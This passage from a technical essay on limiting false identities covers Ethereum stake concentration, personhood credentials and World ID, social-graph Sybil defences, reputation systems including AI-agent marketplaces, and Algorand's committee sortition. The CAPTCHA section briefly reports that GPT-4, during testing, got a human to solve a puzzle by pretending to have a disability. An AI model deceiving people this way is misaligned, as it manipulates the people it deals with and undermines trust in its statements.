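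The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who steals validators' keys, since slashing then takes the owners' money. The thief's cost is that of breaking into enough operators' systems.

### Many validators, fewer operators

Ethereum had about 881,000 validators at the end of September 2026. A validator is a key with a deposit, and one operator can run thousands, so the count doesn't show how many independent parties there are. Until 2025 a validator's stake counted only up to 32 ETH, so large holders had to run many validators. The Pectra upgrade raised this limit to 2,048 ETH and let operators merge validators, which lowers the count even if no operator leaves. The count has since fallen from nearly 1.1 million, while the total stake has reached a record.

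Bitmine, a company that buys ETH as an investment, had 5,227,037 ETH staked on 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitmine Immersion Technologies Values Staked Ether (ETH) at $12.3 Billion* (2026). That is about 12% of the September pool. The company would have the same influence whether it split this stake among over 163,000 validators with 32 ETH each or about 2,600 with 2,048 ETH each.

The largest provider, Lido, pools its customers' deposits. The Block's *Ethereum staking hits all-time high with almost 30% of ETH supply locked* put Lido's share at about 24% of staked ETH when Bitmine had staked only about 1.25 million ETH. If Lido still had that share and acted as a single party, it and Bitmine would together have about 36%, enough to stop blocks from becoming final. This probably overstates the danger, because the total amount of staked ETH has grown since then and Lido divides its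 deposits among many separate operators, although they all depend on Lido's software and rules.

The number of validators is a worse measure than the smallest number of parties that would have to fail or collude to control a third of the stake. Validators that share an owner, a hosting company or critical software should count as one party. After a security incident at one infrastructure provider, the wallet company MetaMask began to withdraw the affected validators as a precaution. Thompson reports that Ethereum's withdrawal queue grew from 166,000 to 851,000 ETH in three days. The increase is about 1.6% of the total stake, or over 21,000 validators of 32 ETH each.

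### Does buying in count as permission?

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden give two replies to people who call proof of stake permissioned because newcomers need someone to sell them coins. They compare buying coins to buying mining hardware, and they point out that a permissioned system fixes its list of members in advance, while in proof of stake the list depends on which payments the protocol confirms. The circle of payments shows that this difference affects what a protocol can guarantee.

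A stronger objection is that a deposit counts only once the existing validators have confirmed it, so they could refuse to let anyone in. A new Bitcoin miner can start mining without approval, although a hostile majority could ignore its blocks. But if Byzantine validators stay within the fault bound of less than a third of the stake, and the other assumptions hold, liveness guarantees that a valid deposit eventually goes through.

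### Rule by wealth

Another common objection is that proof of stake merely replaces rule by whoever has the most identities with rule by whoever has the most money. This is partly true, since a party with a third of the stake can block decisions, and only those who lock up coins receive rewards. At Ethereum's current rate of newly issued rewards, 2.53% a year, a validator who reinvests everything has 28% more ETH after ten years, while someone who never stakes gains none.

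Defenders of proof of stake can reply that proof of work favours the rich too, since hashrate costs money and large miners often get cheaper electricity and machines. If all validators reinvest their rewards, proportional rewards don't change their relative shares. Money is also a better basis for a fault bound than free identities, because an attacker has to acquire it and can lose it.

Requiring deposits is a convincing defence for a payment ledger as long as no small group controls a third of the stake. Validators only have to agree on which valid payments came first, so their wealth matters little. It matters much more when a community votes on how to spend shared funds or whom to expel. If each person is supposed to have one vote, weighting votes by deposits gives the wrong result even when every participant is honest.

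## Issuing one credential per person

A community that wants one vote per person needs somebody to check that nobody has more than one. Douceur's argument allows for a central authority, and an authority that issues each person a single credential can restore the fault bound, no matter how many keys an attacker generates.

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office, with some evidence of being a real person.
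2. The issuer checks whether this person already has a credential.
3. If not, the issuer approves a public key that the person has generated. The private key stays on the person's phone.
4. The person uses the private key to prove to a website or voting system that they hold a valid credential.
5. The issuer cancels the credential if the holder loses it, dies or turns out to have two.

Checking for duplicates is the hardest part. A clerk can see that the applicant is human, but not whether the same applicant visited another office last week.

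### Ways to check for duplicates

An issuer can rely on documents that a state already limits to one per person. Many passports contain a chip with data signed by the state, which nobody can forge without the state's private key. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that the issuer can record that somebody has used an ID number without recording which key they received. The government of British Columbia already issues such a credential. But people with two nationalities may have two passports. Documents without a chip also need to be inspected in person, because AI can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence.

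Biometric systems measure a part of the body, such as the iris, and compare it with the records of everyone already enrolled. Nearly everyone can enroll, including people without identity documents. However, the scanner has to be trustworthy, and matching errors become more common as more people enroll.

In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed pseudonym parties, which need neither documents nor scans. Everyone who wants a credential comes to a public place, the organisers close the doors at a set time, and each person gets one credential on the way out. Nobody can be in two places at once, so the method meets Douceur's condition that everyone must be tested at the same moment. Parties in different cities have to be simultaneous, or a traveller could collect a credential at each. People also have to keep attending, which is hard for those who are ill or working at that hour. People at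 one party can't directly check whether the organisers of another invented some attendees. Encointer, a cryptocurrency project, tries to make such fraud harder by sending participants to small meetings at randomly chosen places.

The simplest method is a trusted registrar that already knows its members, such as a university or a professional association. This works well for elections within the organisation, but outsiders can't join and everyone depends on the registrar's honesty.

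### Why puzzles for humans fail

Many websites use CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles such as reading distorted letters, to keep out automated accounts. These puzzles were never a good test of uniqueness because they check that a human is present but not which human. One person can solve a new puzzle for each new account, just as one processor can pass Douceur's tests one after another. According to Adler and colleagues, attackers can use automated scripts to hire people to solve CAPTCHAs for fractions of a cent each. At that price, the puzzles for 500,000 false accounts cost under $5,000.

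Idena, a cryptocurrency project, tried to limit each person to one identity by having all its members solve puzzles in the same two-minute window, which leaves no time to do a second set. But this only works if software can't solve the puzzles. Otherwise an attacker can run thousands of copies of a program during those two minutes, and the number of identities depends on computing power.

AI models that process images could already solve some types of CAPTCHA in 2024, and they have improved a lot since. Before that, testers found that GPT-4, working only with text, could get a human to solve one by pretending to have a disability. Designers can make the puzzles harder, but Adler and colleagues expect it to become increasingly difficult to find puzzles that all people can solve easily and AI can't.

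### How matching errors add up

Suppose a biometric system mistakes two different people for the same person with probability p. It compares each newcomer with all N people already enrolled, and each comparison comes out right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the system wrongly refuses an honest newcomer with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| People enrolled | Refused if p = 10⁻⁹ | Refused if p = 10⁻¹² |
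|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | 99.97% | 0.8% |

A false match rate of one in a million is good enough for unlocking a phone, because the phone compares each face only with its owner's. A system that issues one credential per person has to compare each new applicant's face with every face already enrolled. With 100 million people enrolled, it would refuse almost every new applicant at the same rate. Even at one in a billion, it would turn away about five million honest people while enrolling 100 million, assuming nobody tried twice.

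The issuer can reduce the false-match rate p by requiring a closer match, for example in both eyes instead of one. If each eye has an independent false-match rate of one in a million, both eyes match by accident once in 10¹² comparisons. But then an attacker has to disguise only one eye to seem new. The stricter the definition of a match, the more real duplicates the system misses.

Attackers can exploit even a low rate of missed duplicates by trying repeatedly. Suppose the system fails to recognise 1% of returning people. If an attacker sends 1,000 helpers for a second scan, about ten of them get another credential. If each helper tries 100 times and the attempts are independent, about 630 get one. The issuer therefore has to limit attempts, but it can't distinguish an honest person who was wrongly refused from a cheat. It has to give everyone it refuses some way to appeal, probably with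 documents.

Published error rates can also be too optimistic. Adler and colleagues warn that accuracy may differ between demographic groups, and quote the US standards agency NIST as saying that false match rates don't account for spoofing.

### A separate pseudonym for every service

If people showed the same public key everywhere, websites could combine their records and track each person across sites. Adler and colleagues therefore propose personhood credentials. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link the holder's activity on different services, even if the issuer and the services share all their data. The idea builds on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s.

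One scheme starts with a list of the public keys of all valid credentials. Suppose Ann wants to join a forum. Her phone computes a number called a nullifier from her private key and the forum's name, for instance by hashing them together. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum, without revealing anything else, that Ann knows the private key for some public key on the list and that she computed the nullifier from that private key and the forum's name.

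The forum stores the nullifier. If Ann tries to open a second account, her phone has to produce the same number again, and the forum refuses. If she joins a dating site, the site gets a different number, and nobody can tell that both numbers belong to the same person. The issuer can't tell either, because it doesn't know her private key. (It would be a mistake to compute the nullifier from the public key. The issuer could then do the same for every key on its list and find Ann's.)

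In an election, the name of the ballot can replace the name of the forum. Nobody can then vote twice in one ballot or connect a member's votes in different ballots.

Cancelling a credential without giving up privacy is harder. To remove a lost key from the list, the issuer has to keep a record that links people to keys. Adler and colleagues suggest that some issuers could keep no such record and let credentials expire quickly. If credentials last 90 days, someone who loses their phone waits at most 90 days for a new credential.

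A new private key also produces new nullifiers, so the forum can't link Ann's replacement credential to her old account. She could keep that account and open another. The forum can prevent this by regularly asking members for a fresh proof, which the old key can't produce once it is off the list. But a banned member could still return under a new pseudonym after each replacement, unless the issuer makes people renew with the same key.

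The cryptography hides only the credential. Websites can still recognise people by their browsers, and a dishonest site might trick users into uploading a passport by claiming that their credential needs checking.

### World ID

The largest system in use is World, formerly Worldcoin. People look into a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs their face and irises. They receive a World ID if the system doesn't recognise them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI when they wrote their proposal, which states that it endorses no particular system.

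According to Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World's currency, Orbs had verified more than 18 million people by July 2026. That is about 0.2% of the world's population and three times as many people as had signed up by July 2024, but only slightly more than the 17.9 million that Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April. Eightco also reports that 39 million people have joined World's network, but a service that limits each person to one account should count only those an Orb has verified. People in over 150 countries can now download the identity app, but according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), they still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are human.

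Other systems are far smaller. Adler and colleagues put Proof of Humanity at roughly 17,000 members in 2022 and Idena at several thousand.

Regulators have objected mainly to how World obtains consent and how much data it collects. In Kenya, Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, challenged the collection of iris and face images in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The High Court ruled in its favour in May 2025 and, as Katiba Institute reports, prohibited further collection. The court also gave the companies seven days to delete the biometric data they had collected from Kenyan residents, according to the law firm Michalsons. Torpey writes in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) that the court found World had induced people to consent by giving them its currency.

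The Philippine privacy commission announced a similar order in October 2025. BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* lists undue influence, lack of transparency and excessive collection of biometric data among the grounds. The company said it would ask the commission to reconsider. A local operator told the Daily Tribune, in *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025), "We don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data". In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had ordered World to stop scanning, and authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also intervened. Adler and colleagues note that governments have lifted some of the earlier restrictions.

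These orders point to a conflict between privacy and uniqueness, though none shows that anyone got two World IDs. Any biometric issuer has to keep some data computed from each person's body, even if encrypted or split among several computers, to compare newcomers with. If a court orders the issuer to delete this data too, those people can enrol again elsewhere, so the issuer has to cancel their old credentials at the same time.

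### What a false account costs

Most websites still try to limit accounts by asking for a phone number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, tracked the prices of text-message verifications across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers' university, Cambridge, published average prices for several large platforms. The table shows the estimated cost, at those prices, of 500,000 false accounts, which would make up a third of all accounts on a platform with a million honest ones.

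| Platform | Average price per verification | Cost of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 | $40,000 |
| X | $0.10 | $50,000 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $60,000 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $445,000 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $510,000 |

When the researchers paid to verify false US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which platforms can often recognise. If providers charged for failures, 500,000 working accounts at Meta's average price would cost about $190,000 from the worse provider and at most $44,000 from the better one.

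Prices also rise with demand, by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before national elections. But these increases would hardly stop an attacker. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Providers also keep millions of verifications in stock for the US and the UK.

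A personhood credential should be more expensive, because the attacker needs a different person for each one. Suppose a group has a million members and people will sell their credentials for $20. To control a third of the group, an attacker could buy 500,000 credentials from people who haven't joined, for $10 million. As with Ethereum's stake, it is cheaper to buy out existing members, which takes a third of a million credentials, for about $6.7 million. The $20 price is an assumption, but anyone judging a real system can find out what its credentials sell for and do the same calculation.

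### Selling, renting and coercion

Adler and colleagues argue that limiting people to one credential makes them reluctant to sell it, because they would lose access to every service that requires one. This argument is good against permanent sales but weaker against renting. Someone who doesn't care about a particular ballot loses nothing by voting as a buyer instructs, and can still use the credential everywhere else. The seller can also rent it to a different buyer for each service, and the services won't notice because each sees a separate pseudonym. The payments that troubled the Kenyan court suggest that some people would accept quite a small sum.

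Issuers can make resale harder by checking periodically that the original owner still has the credential. World's product for Zoom calls compares the face image from the Orb with a new selfie and with the video of the call. Torpey reports that a check lasts 24 hours by default and that employers can extend this to 30 days. Such checks stop a thief, or a buyer who has only the phone, but not a seller who passes the face check in person and then hands over the account or votes as told.

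Easy replacement also lowers the value of a stolen or bought credential, because the owner can cancel it the next day. But Adler and colleagues warn that if replacement is too easy, the issuer can no longer enforce the limit of one credential per person.

Coercion is a problem even if every credential stays with its owner. A polling booth prevents an employer or a relative from watching somebody vote, but a phone doesn't. Estonia's online elections let people vote again and count only the last vote, so a voter can undo a vote cast under pressure. A system with nullifiers could do the same by replacing the earlier vote that has the same nullifier. This doesn't help if somebody else keeps the voter's phone until voting closes.

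People can also come under pressure when they enrol. World offers to place Orbs in companies' offices so that employees can sign up there, and an employee may find it hard to refuse a scan the employer has arranged.

### Several issuers

With only one issuer, anyone who objects to its methods has to accept them or stay out, and the issuer becomes very powerful. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. People could choose between, say, a passport office and an iris scanner.

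Accepting several issuers lowers the fault bound, because one person can again have several identities. If a service accepts k issuers and honest people use only one each, attackers hold a third of the accounts once they make up 1/(2k + 1) of the people. With three issuers, that fraction is one seventh. For example, 100 attackers in a group with 600 honest members would hold 300 of the 900 accounts.

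A service can limit the damage by choosing issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could check privately whether someone has already used that card with another issuer. Without either safeguard, a service should calculate with the lower bound.

Having several issuers also leaves fewer people out. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may be unable to renew their papers, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Excluding these people is unfair, and it also makes attacks easier. If 200,000 of a million honest people can't enrol, the attacker needs 400,000 false credentials instead of 500,000.

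### When the issuer cheats

An issuer can add its own keys to the list without enrolling anybody, so it can still create identities at will. The zero-knowledge proofs make this fraud harder to detect, because a service can't distinguish an invented person from a real one who wants privacy.

Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. If the issuer keeps no record of who owns each key, auditors can't pick keys from the list and ask to meet their owners, but they can count the people who enrol at an office each day and compare this with the number of new keys. This is easiest at a pseudonym party, where everyone present can count the people in the room. A public list also allows a rough check, since a country with nine million adults shouldn't have ten million credentials. But this check wouldn't reveal that an issuer had invented 300,000 people if many adults hadn't enrolled.

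Another option is to divide the power to issue credentials. If a new key needs signatures from five of seven registrars, four corrupt ones can't invent a person, though three can block all new enrolments by refusing to sign. This works only if the registrars check applicants independently. If all seven rely on the same scanner or passport database, whoever controls it can still invent as many people as they like.

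## Using trust relations to limit false identities

A community without an issuer that everyone trusts can still use its members' relationships to limit false identities. An attacker can create any number of identities and link them together, but a link to an honest person needs that person's consent. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky et al., 2006) calls a link between a Sybil and an honest person an attack edge. An attacker who has won the trust of 20 honest people has 20 attack edges, however many Sybils the attacker creates.

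Ordinary vouching loses this advantage because, by Douceur's Lemma 3, a few faulty entities that have been accepted can vouch for any number of others. SybilGuard instead limits how many newcomers can be accepted through each link.

### Routes that merge

Each participant in SybilGuard makes a fixed random table of their friends. For example, under Ann's table, messages from Ben might always go to Carl, and messages from Carl to Dana. No two entries lead to the same friend. A random route follows these tables from person to person for a set number of steps. If two routes cross the same link in the same direction, they stay together from then on.

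1. A newcomer sends their public key along a random route, and the people on the route record it.
2. A member who wants to check the newcomer, called the verifier, follows a route of their own.
3. The verifier accepts the newcomer if the two routes meet and the person at the meeting point has recorded the newcomer's key.

Honest routes usually meet, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. If two people each pick 2,000 names at random from a list of a million, their picks will have four names in common on average, with about a 2% chance of having none.

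A Sybil's route can meet an honest verifier's route only by crossing an attack edge, unless the verifier's route enters the Sybil region. All routes that cross the same attack edge merge, so they differ only in how many steps they have left. SybilGuard accepts one identity for each number of remaining steps. A network of a million people needs routes of about 2,000 steps, so each attack edge lets in at most about 2,000 Sybils.

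*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaced the one long route with thousands of short ones and counted only the last link of each. In a simulated network with a million people and 11 million links, everyone had 10,000 routes of ten steps, so two honest people shared four or five last links on average. The attacker gets at most ten last links per attack edge in each set of routes, and few of these match any of the verifier's. Some of the verifier's own routes will cross attack edges, so SybilLimit also caps how many newcomers can get in through any one last link.

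| With a million honest members | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per route | about 2,000 | 10 |
| Sybils accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybils to reach one third | 250 | 50,000 |

Other schemes of this type can't do much better. An attacker can attach a few Sybils to each attack edge, and the result looks like any other social network. Yu and colleagues proved that every such scheme therefore accepts at least a constant number of Sybils per attack edge.

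With these schemes, the fault bound limits how many honest people an attacker can fool. The schemes don't quite produce the membership list that a quorum protocol needs, because each verifier ends up with a slightly different list. The members would still have to agree on a common one.

### Does the honest network mix fast enough?

Both schemes assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, which means that a walk from each person to a random friend soon reaches a point almost independent of where it started. If honest people form two groups with few links between them, routes from one group rarely reach the other. A verifier in the first group then can't distinguish the second group from Sybils behind a few attack edges.

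Yu and colleagues found that 10 steps were enough on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal, and 15 on DBLP, a database of computer science papers in which co-authors count as linked. In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), Mohaisen, Yun and Kim object that this test left out people with few links, which makes a network mix faster, and didn't measure how many honest people the scheme rejected. When they measured mixing directly, most networks needed 100 to 400 steps to come reasonably close to full mixing, and LiveJournal needed 1,500 to 2,500. These figures are for the worst starting points. Most needed fewer steps, but still more than 10 or 15.

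Longer routes weaken the guarantee. In a network with n honest people and g attack edges, the chance that a randomly chosen honest person's route of w steps crosses an attack edge is at most gw/n. With a million honest people, this limit reaches 100% at 100,000 attack edges for ten-step routes and at about 3,300 for 300-step routes. Longer routes also let in more Sybils per attack edge, because the number of steps left after crossing the edge can take more values.

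Mohaisen and colleagues also noticed that networks whose links reflect real acquaintance, such as co-authorship, tend to mix slowly. Some networks with looser links mix faster, although LiveJournal has loose links and mixes very slowly. This pattern is awkward for designers because attackers can easily get attack edges in networks with loose links, but not in those based on real acquaintance.

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other schemes. Despite their differences, all four in effect ranked people by how well connected they were to a trusted starting point, with members of its community ranked first. An existing algorithm for finding communities did about as well.

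Viswanath and colleagues took a network of 512 honest people, attached 256 Sybils by 40 links, and gradually rewired the honest part into two separate communities. The schemes' accuracy fell until they did little better than guessing. Across eight real networks, accuracy also fell as community structure grew stronger, with a correlation of −0.81. An attacker can also do more damage by choosing victims close to the trusted person.

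### Real Sybils on Renren

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied 667,723 false accounts caught by Renren, then China's largest social network. Most had no Sybil friends (the paper gives the share as over 70% in one place and 80% in another), although earlier work had expected Sybils to befriend each other to look legitimate.

The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils. They had 134,941 links to each other and 9,848,881 links to real users (attack edges), an average of 155 attack edges per Sybil. At ten Sybils per attack edge, SybilLimit's bound would allow 98 million Sybils in a network with 120 million users. The links between Sybils seem to have been accidental, because attackers used software that finds popular users to befriend, and it sometimes picked other Sybils, which accept nearly every request.

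Attack edges were easy to create because users accepted 26% of the Sybils' friend requests, compared with 79% of requests from normal users. At the 26% rate, an attacker needs about 190,000 requests to get 50,000 attack edges.

The sample may understate clustering. About 100,000 of the accounts came from a detector that looked partly for users whose friends didn't know each other, so it would tend to miss a tight cluster of Sybils. But the other 560,000 came from Renren's older methods, and the number of attack edges is damaging however the Sybils were connected to each other. SybilGuard's designers had in mind strong ties, such as those between colleagues or relatives, and the Renren data show that friend lists on a social network are a poor substitute for them.

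### Ranking suspects at Tuenti

SybilRank has the more modest aim of telling a company's staff which accounts to check first. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed it for a company that can see its whole network. The company first gives trust to a few accounts it knows are real, called seeds. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. Sybils would eventually get their share too, so SybilRank stops before much trust has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Placing seeds in many communities can reduce the problem that Viswanath and colleagues found.

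Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, had 14 employees checking accounts that users had reported, of which only about 5% were fake. Almost all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake, as were about 90% of the top 200,000. By checking those 200,000 accounts instead, staff could find about 18 times as many fake accounts in the same time. But these figures don't show how many fake accounts remained among the other users, so they can't establish a fault bound.

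In response to the Renren study, Cao and colleagues correctly point out that SybilRank doesn't need Sybils to cluster. It only needs them to have few attack edges, which are links to real users. But the Renren Sybils had many attack edges. A company could avoid this problem by counting only strong relationships.

A later system, Íntegro, also takes into account which real users are likely to befriend fakes. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro's precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. Since precision can't exceed 100%, SybilRank's was at most 10% where the improvement was tenfold, so it didn't repeat its earlier success at Tuenti in every part of the later test.

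### Why reputation needs a starting point

Reputation systems record who has dealt with whom and how it went, then compute a score for each participant. A reputation system is Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their standing by creating Sybils. It is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric system is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as one that gives everybody the same score.

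Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 sellers. Ann has the best score and Eve has a poor one. Eve creates 999 Sybils, one to imitate each of the other sellers, and has them rate each other and her exactly as the real sellers do. The pattern of ratings now consists of two mirror images joined at Eve. A symmetric system can't distinguish Ann from her double, so it must give them the same score. Eve now controls an identity with a score as good as anyone's, although no honest seller has rated it.

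An asymmetric system treats some participants differently from the start. SybilGuard does this by taking the point of view of the verifier, who knows that their own identity is honest. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof, including ones that measure how much trust can flow to a participant from a fixed source. This isn't enough for voting because, as Yu and colleagues point out, existing defences of this kind let every Sybil get the same score as its owner. An attacker can't raise their own score by creating Sybils, but they can vote with that score under a thousand identities.

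### Seeds in EigenTrust

EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, avoids this by dividing a fixed total of trust among all participants. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, gives the formula as

t_new = (1 − ε) Cᵀ t_old + ε p.

Here t lists everyone's current trust, and C records how each participant divides their trust among the others. Each step distributes a share 1 − ε of all trust according to C and returns the rest to the participants listed in p. The system repeats this step until the values in t settle.

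The choice of p determines whether Sybils gain anything. If p gives every identity an equal share, the system is symmetric. Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants and 9,000 Sybils, and neither group trusts the other. The Sybils still end up with 90% of the trust, because they receive 90% of what p distributes.

Suppose p contains only honest seeds, and honest participants mistakenly place a share f of their trust in Sybils, who pass none back. The Sybils' total trust is then (1 − ε)f/ε times the honest total. With ε = 0.15 and f = 1%, Sybils hold 5.4% of all trust, regardless of how many Sybils there are. With the same ε, their share reaches one third when f is 8.8%.

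Somebody has to choose the seeds, so the system again has an authority. If an attacker controls four of ten equally weighted seeds, the attacker's identities can hold 40% of all trust without fooling anybody else. Honest newcomers whom the seeds' contacts don't know get almost no trust. A larger ε makes the system less sensitive to misplaced trust but gives the seeds more power, since together they always hold at least a share ε of the total.

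### Reputation for AI agents

Several recent proposals apply these ideas to AI agents that hire or judge one another. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, which ranks the agents in a marketplace by how often others use them and how well they perform. The hiring agents report the results. The paper reports that the ranking resisted Sybil-style manipulation in simulations.

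Several defences have been suggested for a marketplace where agents report which other agents they hire and how often they call them. Agents sign their reports, the agents they hired can confirm the number of calls, the marketplace audits perhaps 1–5% of the reported relationships, and new identities start with little influence. Confirmation works when one side is honest, but if two Sybils hire each other, the same attacker writes the report and confirms it. The marketplace can also look for tight clusters of agents with sudden bursts of mutual calls, though a patient attacker could build up the calls slowly.

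Every newcomer also starts with a rank above zero. If all newcomers start equal, the Sybils' combined rank grows with their number, as it does in EigenTrust without seeds. Krishanamachari and Rajesh give more weight to agents that are verified or have put down a stake. This is sensible, but the limit on the attacker then comes from the verification or the stake.

In Johnson's protocol, agents vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base. An agent's voting weight combines its EigenTrust score with its record of accepted contributions and votes that matched the final decision. The seeds protect only the EigenTrust score. An agent's identity is just an API key (a password for software), and the protocol gives every agent a weight of at least w_min, so m Sybils together have a weight of at least m·w_min. If 100 established agents have a weight of 0.8 each and w_min is 0.05, then 800 Sybils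 with the minimum weight hold a third of the total.

New agents can't review contributions until they have built a good record. This slows an attacker down, but software can build hundreds of records at once. In Johnson's simulation of 100 agents, weighting votes by reputation improved the precision of decisions by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under stress. Johnson leaves a full analysis of attacks to later work, so these gains don't show how well the protocol would work against an attacker who keeps adding identities.

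Even a well-earned reputation may be a poor predictor of an agent's next action. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that EigenTrust assumes fairly stable identities, whereas an agent's owner can replace the program behind a trusted key overnight. An agent can also earn trust on one topic and abuse it on another. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep separate scores for different topics and tie each key to a particular program and a responsible user. Someone who replaces the program then can't automatically keep its reputation, but the network still has to check that 800 responsible users are 800 different people.

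## Drawing committees at random

A network with a sound way to weight votes may still have too many voters. If 10,000 members each send a vote to every other member, one round of voting takes about 100 million messages, and most agreement protocols need several rounds. Large systems therefore let a small random committee decide for everyone. If a committee of 500 sends its votes to all 10,000 members, a round takes about 5 million messages.

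A random committee tends to have the same make-up as the group it is drawn from. Suppose a network has 1,000 honest members with one identity each, and an attacker with 9,000 Sybils. If every identity has the same chance of a seat, about 90% of the committee will be Sybils, and a larger committee only brings the share closer to 90%. The designer therefore has to weight the draw by a scarce resource such as stake, or limit each person to one credential.

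### A lottery without an organiser

Whoever runs the draw could rig it, so Chen and Micali (2016), in *Algorand*, proposed a lottery with no operator. They called it cryptographic sortition, after the old practice of choosing officials by lot in Athens, Florence and Venice. Each member privately draws their own ticket and can later prove what it was.

The ticket comes from a verifiable random function (VRF). A member applies the function to an input with their private key and gets a hash and a proof. The hash looks random to anyone without the private key. The member can't influence it, because each key gives exactly one hash for each input. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to check the hash. Many ordinary signature schemes are unsuitable because one key can produce many valid signatures for the same message, so a member could keep signing until a ticket won.

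A later paper with the same title, Gilad, Hemo and colleagues' *Algorand*, describes the draw in detail:

1. Everyone knows a random number called the seed, and the ledger shows how many coins belong to each public key.
2. Ann's computer applies the VRF to the seed and the name of a role, such as the committee for the third step of the current round.
3. It converts the hash to a fraction between 0 and 1, which determines how many seats Ann gets.
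4. If she has at least one seat, she sends out her vote together with the proof. Otherwise she sends nothing.
5. The other members check the proof, work out her number of seats for themselves and count her vote that many times.

Suppose there are a million coins and the committee should have 1,000 seats on average, so each coin wins a seat with probability 0.001. Ann has 2,000 coins, so she gets two seats on average. Her chance of getting no seat is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%, and her chance of getting exactly one is 27.1%. She therefore gets no seat if her fraction is below 0.135, one seat if it is between 0.135 and 0.406, and so on.

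Ann gains nothing by splitting her coins between keys. Her number of seats follows a binomial distribution with 2,000 trials and probability 0.001. If she moves 500 coins to a second key, the seats won by her two keys follow binomial distributions with 1,500 and 500 trials and the same probability, so their sum has the original distribution. The same is true if she uses 2,000 keys with one coin each. Splitting makes no difference only because one key can win several seats. If each key could win at most one, Ann would average 0.86 seats with a single key and two seats with 2,000 keys.

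### How large a committee has to be

A committee can have a larger Byzantine share than the whole network by bad luck. If Byzantine members hold 25% of the weight, the probability that they get at least k of n seats is

Σ C(n, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(n−i), summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i seats out of n. The table applies this to the two usual fault bounds.

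| Seats | Byzantine members get a third or more | Byzantine members get half or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 5 (7 seats) | 1 in 72 (10 seats) |
| 100 | 1 in 36 (34 seats) | 1 in 15 million (50 seats) |
| 500 | 1 in 63,000 (167 seats) | practically never (250 seats) |

A ledger that draws a committee every ten seconds draws about 32 million in ten years. With 500 seats and a one-third bound, the chance of a bad committee is one in 63,000 per draw, so one would come up about once a week.

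For the chance of even one bad committee in ten years to stay below 1%, each draw's probability of failure must be at most one in 3.2 billion, which requires about 1,100 seats per committee. At this size, every 40 extra seats roughly halve the probability of failure, so a system that draws ten times as many committees needs only about 130 more seats in each.

The required committee size depends far more on the Byzantine share. For the same ten-year guarantee, a committee needs about 400 seats if the share is 20%, and about 7,400 if it is 30%. If the share is one third, no size is enough, because the average committee is already at the limit. A network that relies on committees therefore can't use its whole fault bound. Its designer has to assume a Byzantine share well below one third, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the actual share is higher than assumed.

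### What Algorand and Ethereum chose

Gilad and colleagues assume that honest people hold 80% of the money. Their ordinary committees have 2,000 seats on average. Nobody knows exactly how many seats a particular draw has filled, so the quorum is a fixed number, and a result needs more than 1,370 votes.

On average, 1,600 seats are honest and 400 are Byzantine. The committee could fail if the honest members have too few seats to reach the quorum by themselves, or if the attacker divides them into two halves, votes with both, and pushes both over the quorum. Each half would have 800 + 400 = 1,200 votes on average, so the second failure also requires an unlucky draw. Gilad and colleagues calculated that the probability of either failure is 5 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 200 million. For the step that makes a block final, which has to be safe even on a slow network, they use 10,000 seats and a quorum of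 74%.

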